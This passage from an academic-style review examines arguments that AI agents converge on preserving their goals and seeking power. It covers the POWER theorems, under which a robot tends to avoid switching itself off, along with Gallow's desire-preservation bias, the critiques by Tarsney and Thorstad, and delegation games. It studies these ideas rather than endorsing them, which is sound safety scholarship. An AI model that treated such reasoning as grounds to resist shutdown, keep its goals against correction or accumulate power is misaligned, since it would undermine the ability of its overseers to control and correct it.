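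A successor may also differ in how hard it pursues the goal. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilizers, which limit the damage from a badly specified goal by picking at random from, say, the top 1% of a trusted set of options instead of taking the option that scores best. They note that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve this method when it improves itself or builds new agents. Its successor could therefore have the same goal but behave far more dangerously.

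### Making a better successor

Step 4 looks like a tautology if a "better" successor means one that does better at the maker's goal. Sourbut acknowledges this but says the step may not be so tautological if robust delegation faces insuperable obstacles. It might be impossible to make a successor that is more capable and can also be relied on to keep the goal. In the worked example, this would mean the goal never survives with a probability above 80%.

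Demski and Garrabrant explain why such reliability is hard to establish. A successor is useful partly because it can work out things its maker can't, so the maker can't predict its decisions or check them in advance, and needs to trust it to use its intelligence for the right purpose. They compare this to a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city and trusts her future self with the details.

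Two logical problems arise when an agent trusts its successor or future self. The agent might base this trust on a belief that whatever its own kind of reasoning can prove is true. But if a system can prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system can prove it, then by Löb's theorem it can prove anything, including falsehoods. If the agent instead trusts its future self for no reason, it can put off a task forever, because it always believes it will do the task later. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox. A deliberator that takes step 4 too seriously is in real danger of this, since if it improves itself in every round, it never attempts the goal.

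The formal results Demski and Garrabrant describe cover only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one. But step 4 only requires the odds that a successor is trustworthy to be good enough to justify the risk, not proof. People routinely train assistants and found organisations on that basis, though their experience is mostly with successors of roughly human ability. Demski and Garrabrant also mention royal succession and organisations that drift from their purpose, and neither example gives much reason to assume that goals survive well.

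### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Arguments for instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. It can do everything the goal requires until it abandons the goal, and after that it has no reason to take the means because it no longer has the goal.

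A critic of the argument on the discussion site LessWrong simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She knows this, but she paints all day without pressing the button. The next day she doesn't paint, because she no longer wants a blue wall. According to Southan and colleagues, she was never means-irrational.

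The obvious objection is that Marian was irrational not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew it never would be without the button. Southan and colleagues reply that means-rationality normally forbids people from depriving themselves of something they will need later, except when that thing is the goal itself. An agent that loses a goal no longer has it when the failure happens. The reader answers that irrationality consists in not taking a necessary means, regardless of when the failure happens, and that keeping the goal was a necessary means.

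Other readers suggested that the disagreement was about how an agent values the future. Let V₀ be what it values now and Vₜ what it will value at a later time t, when the world is in state sₜ. An agent that maximises the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) judges every future state by its present values, so it normally resists changes to them. An agent that maximises the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ) judges each state by the values it will have at the time, so it would like to acquire goals that are very easy to satisfy. Southan denied assuming either. An agent could use its current goal to evaluate the future and still regard failure as irrelevant once it no longer has that goal. Seth Herd, another reader, objected that people don't usually call something a goal if the agent doesn't care about achieving it.

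Sourbut's argument doesn't directly conflict with the paper. He claims that keeping similarly oriented successors leads to greater success. Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and denies only that means-rationality forbids dropping the goal. Southan described the paper as having a "narrow target" and found it plausible that AI systems would, for other reasons, judge the future by their present values. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental rationality does create a bias towards preserving desires.

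The actor-moment framing also weakens the timing argument. Suppose Marian can't come back tomorrow, so she hires a painter for the second day. If she knowingly hires one who will walk out, she has chosen a bad means to a blue wall, even if the painter never wanted to paint it. Southan and colleagues make an exception only when Marian herself loses the goal. Sourbut treats tomorrow's Marian as another successor, like the painter, which removes the basis for that exception.

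This works only if today's Marian wants the wall to be blue. If she wants to succeed at whatever she happens to want at the time, she has no reason to press the button, and a successor with an easier goal would suit her better. Sourbut assumes that deliberators have the first kind of goal, but his argument doesn't show that they must.

Even an agent that judges the future by its present values may give up part of its goal. One reader imagined a system that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and plans to obtain materials first and then make the paperclips. If killing people couldn't produce any more paperclips in the second step, the system would lose nothing if, during the first step, it dropped its rule against killing. An agent has reason to preserve part of its goal only to the extent that it expects that part to make a difference. This is a worry for safety, because a rule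 that seems unnecessary now may be badly needed later.

### From useful to likely

For Sourbut, whether a deliberator will discover these improvements or be able to act on them is a separate question. He adds only that any system that can reason much like a human could in principle recognise them.

In between, the improvement has to get through Propose, Promote and Act. A thermostat would regulate a room for longer with fresh batteries, but it never proposes changing them. The Sokoban-playing network can compare two routes to a target, but the game has no move that would let it copy itself.

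Some systems persist or multiply without any of this. A gene becomes common by being copied, without needing to represent copying as useful. Here step 3 helps explain which systems are still around to observe, through natural selection rather than foresight. Bostrom makes a different kind of prediction, that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what would help them.

Recognising a benefit doesn't determine how far an agent will go to get it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that superintelligent agents might value their options, as people do, and sometimes act to preserve them, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe to keep them. Sharadin thinks that instrumental reasons to acquire extreme amounts of resources, if they exist at all, are probably very weak. Most people could do more of what they want with an extra million dollars, but few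 would commit a robbery to get it.

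## Comparison with formal theories of agency and power-seeking

Sourbut identifies a deliberator by its inner workings, whereas Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), which influenced Sourbut, defines an optimising system by its behaviour alone. Such a system tends towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. A thermostat together with the room it heats also qualifies.

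Sourbut's definition of proper deliberation would include a jury that weighs both verdicts carefully but is so easily swayed that moving two chairs would change the result. Flint's definition of optimisation would exclude it, because the jury doesn't reliably reach any one verdict.

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, made a different distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can try or evaluate many options before choosing one, like a program searching for the shortest route. A control process gets only one attempt and can't undo a step, like a missile steering towards a target. Natural selection is selection in Demski's sense, but Sourbut would also call it control, because it acts on the world and remains intact after each round. A chess program does both in Demski's sense, since it compares moves in memory and then can't take back the one it plays.

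The causal definition, from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022), is that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent.

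The causal definition differs from Sourbut's in how it classifies trained systems. The Sokoban-playing network compares routes before it moves, so Sourbut would count it as a deliberator. But because its training is over, the network would probably carry on as before if someone changed the rules so that pushing a box pulled it instead. The causal definition would therefore count the training process as an agent, but not the finished network.

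Kenton and colleagues give algorithms for finding agents by experiment, using "mechanism variables" that determine how the ordinary variables in a causal model behave. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the result can depend on whether the modeller includes these variables, even if the two models are essentially the same. It proposes a continuous measure instead of a yes-or-no answer. Sourbut's definition has a similar weakness, since an observer's description of a system can also affect whether it has one candidate or several.

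### Good regulators and good deliberators

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, often summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their regulator observes the system's state and responds to make the outcome vary as little as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state. Its response is therefore a function of the system's state, which is what they meant by a model. This is a weak sense of the word, because if one response were best in every state, a regulator that always gave that response would count as a model.

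Sourbut notes that the good regulator theorem, and John Wentworth's later strengthening of it, separate the regulator from the system and do not account for limits on computation. To meet their standard, a deliberator's Propose would always have to include the best possible proposal, and its Promote would always have to recognise it. Real deliberators have to do both with limited computation, and Sourbut observes that no "good deliberator" theorem yet describes how.

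Such a theorem would have to establish when a deliberator gains more from better judgement than from more proposals. In the normal-distribution model of proposals used earlier, perfect judgement of 10 proposals gained more than imperfect judgement of 100, but the choice also depends on the resources each option requires.

Richens and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever opens a hatch with some probability known only to the agent. For different values of k, the observer asks the agent to pull the lever 100 times and lets it aim for either "the hatch opens at most k times" or "the hatch opens more than k times". If the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most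 k" when k reaches about 30, it is acting as though the probability is about 0.3.

The agent only has to succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent would, and the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. Agents that optimize only for the next step need no such model. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

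The result improves on the good regulator theorem by allowing for imperfect agents. But it doesn't account for limits on computation, and it applies to reactions as much as to deliberation. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would contain the same model without comparing any proposals. The result shows what information a capable system must contain, while a good deliberator theorem would have to show how a system with limited time should use that information.

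### POWER

The best-known power-seeking theorem comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reward function R represents a goal by giving every state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent cares about the future, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an agent gets from state s if it acts optimally. They then define:

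POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E means the average over a range of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction converts the total into an average per step.

For example, suppose a robot in a hallway can either switch itself off for good or enter a workshop. From the workshop it can move to a garden and back as often as it likes, but it can't return to the hallway. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Being off has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. The workshop has a POWER of 2/3, because the robot can spend its time in whichever of two states is better, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. If the robot is very patient, it will switch itself off only if being off has a higher reward than both the workshop and the garden,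 which happens one time in three.

The theorem doesn't require random rewards. It covers every way of shuffling any given reward function's rewards among the states. If the futures available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled, then at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first choice as favour the second. For example, if the rewards for off, workshop and garden are 3, 2 and 1 in some order, a patient robot switches itself off in two of the six orders and enters the workshop in the other four. For agents that maximise their average reward over time, Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

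Seeking POWER isn't always optimal, however. Suppose three rooms are in a row, with doors that let a robot move forwards but not back, and an entrance that opens onto the first and second rooms. For a patient robot, the first room has a POWER of 3/4, because all three rooms are still available from it, while the second has a POWER of 2/3. But the robot should enter the first room only if it likes that room best, which happens one time in three, because otherwise the room is a detour.

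The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that sees the current state, and optimal behaviour. Turner and colleagues caution that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the approach to decision-makers that aren't optimal, but they only speculated that it would apply to advanced trained agents. One reason to doubt this is that the agent in the theorems has the same reward function in every situation, whereas Turner, in his 2023 dialogue with Sourbut, saw almost no evidence that language models pursue the same goal across situations.

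An appendix to the original paper comes closer to Sourbut's concerns. In one example, going left leads to two final states that are easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but two of them each require one specific action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ possible actions. An optimal agent has more POWER on the right, but an agent that has to discover the actions by trial and error has more power in practice on the left. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the best policy the agent knows. In Sourbut's terms, Propose would never generate the two actions, so their availability doesn't help the deliberator.

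### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goal

Gallow gets weaker results because he allows more kinds of goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires, which may concern how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. In a single decision between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. However, he does find three biases.

Sia tends to leave less to chance when she has three or more options. A gamble over many outcomes has a value close to the average, so it is seldom the best option or the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, she chooses the three options with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. Under his assumptions, she chooses each of n options with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three.

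She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she will choose between two prizes tomorrow, and changing her desires today would make her choose the first. Keeping her desires lets her have whichever prize she prefers. If the values of the three possible results are independent draws from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times in three, for the same reason the robot avoids switching itself off. Her third bias is towards having more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, she will wait 80% of the time under the same assumption.

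Sia's bias towards options that lead to more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines that she can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Playing leads to more choices, so random desires make her more likely to play. He also finds no general bias towards resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what she will choose once she is cleverer.

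*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives the best reply. Tarsney defines power as access to a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died, and it has other options too, so an agent with random goals is more likely to choose survival. If greater power lets an agent improve on every lottery it had before, whatever its goal, it will almost certainly choose that power, and will even accept some small risk to get it.

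The disagreement is about whether living idly and being dead are the same outcome. Gallow allows Sia to care about the difference. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as averse to it, so power's usefulness can still make it more likely to seek power. This seems right, but strong preferences about how to reach an outcome would reduce the remaining bias toward power.

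Tarsney also proves a limit on his own approach. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 gets an expected value of 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets 1/2 and 3/5, so it prefers the second. Without knowing more about the agent's goals, nobody can rank the two positions by power in a way that predicts which one it will choose.

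This matters less if an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would appeal to agents with most goals unless they were already doing very well or had to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world of many competing actors, where even the strongest can't realistically gain that much power, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little.

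### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five objections to the theorems.

- They establish something weaker than the pursuit of power to a catastrophic degree.
- They treat an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough for a basic reinforcement learning model to describe it.
- They ignore the choices its designers will make.
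- They identify dangers that may have easy fixes.
- They leave out moral understanding and motivation.

Thorstad also criticizes an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent strips resources from one region of the universe if it can gain enough elsewhere to outweigh its concern for that region. He points out that if the agent's designers make it care most about the region where humans live, it will move resources towards humans.

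He also shows that the counting argument can work in reverse. Suppose the robot in the hallway can enter Dreamland, a large network of harmless states (such as counting sheep) that it can never leave. If 18 such states replace "off" and rewards are still random, a patient robot would go to Dreamland 90% of the time. Either the danger has a simple solution, or a sensible agent would see that the 18 states are much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

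Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that we can learn little about an agent's behaviour by shuffling its values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Neither upbringing nor training assigns values to outcomes at random. Thorstad supports this by reporting that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence, because what a chatbot writes about a hypothetical plan may differ from what an agent would do with real power.

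A defender's best reply, which follows Tarsney's account of the wider argument, is that the theorems only need to identify a default tendency. The danger then depends on whether developers can be confident, before releasing a system, that training has removed that tendency. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But this reply moves most of the argument from mathematics to evidence about training, as Thorstad wanted. The reply to Dreamland has the same weakness. A defender can say that most goals concern the world outside, where the differences between states matter, but that is a claim about which goals are likely rather than a result of counting.

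### How Sourbut's argument differs

| Work | Who acts | Goals covered | Limited computation? | Copies and delegates? | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourbut | One actor-moment | Those that later action could advance | Yes | Yes | No theorem; an informal argument that similar and better successors help, other things equal |
| Turner and colleagues | One lasting, optimal agent | All reward functions over states, compared by shuffling | Only in an appendix | No | Under symmetry conditions, most favour keeping options open |
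| Gallow | One ideally rational agent | Random desires, including about how outcomes come about | No | No | Three biases, some of them slight |
| Tarsney | One agent maximising expected utility | Random goals over final outcomes | No | No | Some kinds of power are convergent, but none ranks every pair of options |
| Thorstad | Turner and colleagues' agent | Asks which goals training would produce | No | No | The same counting can favour harmless confinement |

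The theorems leave out copies because they use Markov decision processes, in which the probabilities of moving between states are the same for every reward function. A loyal copy's behaviour would depend on its maker's goal, so it can't simply be part of the environment. If the robot starts a copy and switches itself off, under POWER this counts as the end of the robot's choices, although the copy could still go to whichever room the robot preferred. A modeller could get around this by treating each possible set of instructions for the copy as a separate action, but would then have to list all the instructions in advance.

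Thorstad's objection to shuffling doesn't apply to Sourbut's argument, which starts with a deliberator that already has a goal and makes no claim about what share of possible goals favour power. Dreamland doesn't affect the argument either, because a surveyor who wants to map a coast has no reason to go there, however many sheep she could count. The objection about oversimplified agents also doesn't apply, because Sourbut assumes limited knowledge and doesn't rely on reinforcement learning. But since the argument starts with a given goal, it does little to help predict what a system with unknown goals will do.

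Tarsney's limit applies only in part. A fixed goal determines which of two successors is better, but an observer who doesn't know the goal may be unable to tell whether the deliberator would prefer a successor that prevents the worst outcome or one that makes the best outcome more likely.

The objection that an agent may not pursue what is useful to it does apply to Sourbut's argument. A defender might reply that pursuing power would have only minor downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow rejects this reply because a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides minor already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

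The objection about morality affects how one should use Sourbut's argument more than whether it is sound. A deliberator that cares about people has reason to create successors that also care about them. The argument therefore implies that deliberators would tend to preserve their values, whether good or bad. It shows that AI systems are dangerous only with a further premise about which values they will have.

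### Delegation games

Sourbut later returned to delegation with Lewis Hammond and Harriet Wood in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024). In a delegation game, several principals, such as people, each hand their decisions to an agent, such as a machine, and the agents interact on their behalf. "Control" here refers to whether an agent acts as its principal would want, which differs from its meaning in the 2022 essay. Cooperation is about whether the agents work well together.

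The paper divides each of these into alignment (how similar the players' preferences are) and capability (how well the players can satisfy those preferences). It gives measures of all four and shows how they determine the principals' welfare. These measures clarify the two terms that Sourbut left vague in his argument for convergence. A "similarly oriented" successor has high alignment, and an "empowered" one has high capability.

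The games also show that making each successor better is not always enough to make the whole group better, which is easy to overlook when there is only one successor. Two self-driving cars may each be loyal to their owners and excellent at driving, but still block each other at a junction. Likewise, a surveyor who hires two good assistants gains little if they both map the same bay. But a delegation game starts with the delegates already in place, so it doesn't show when a deliberator would choose to create them.
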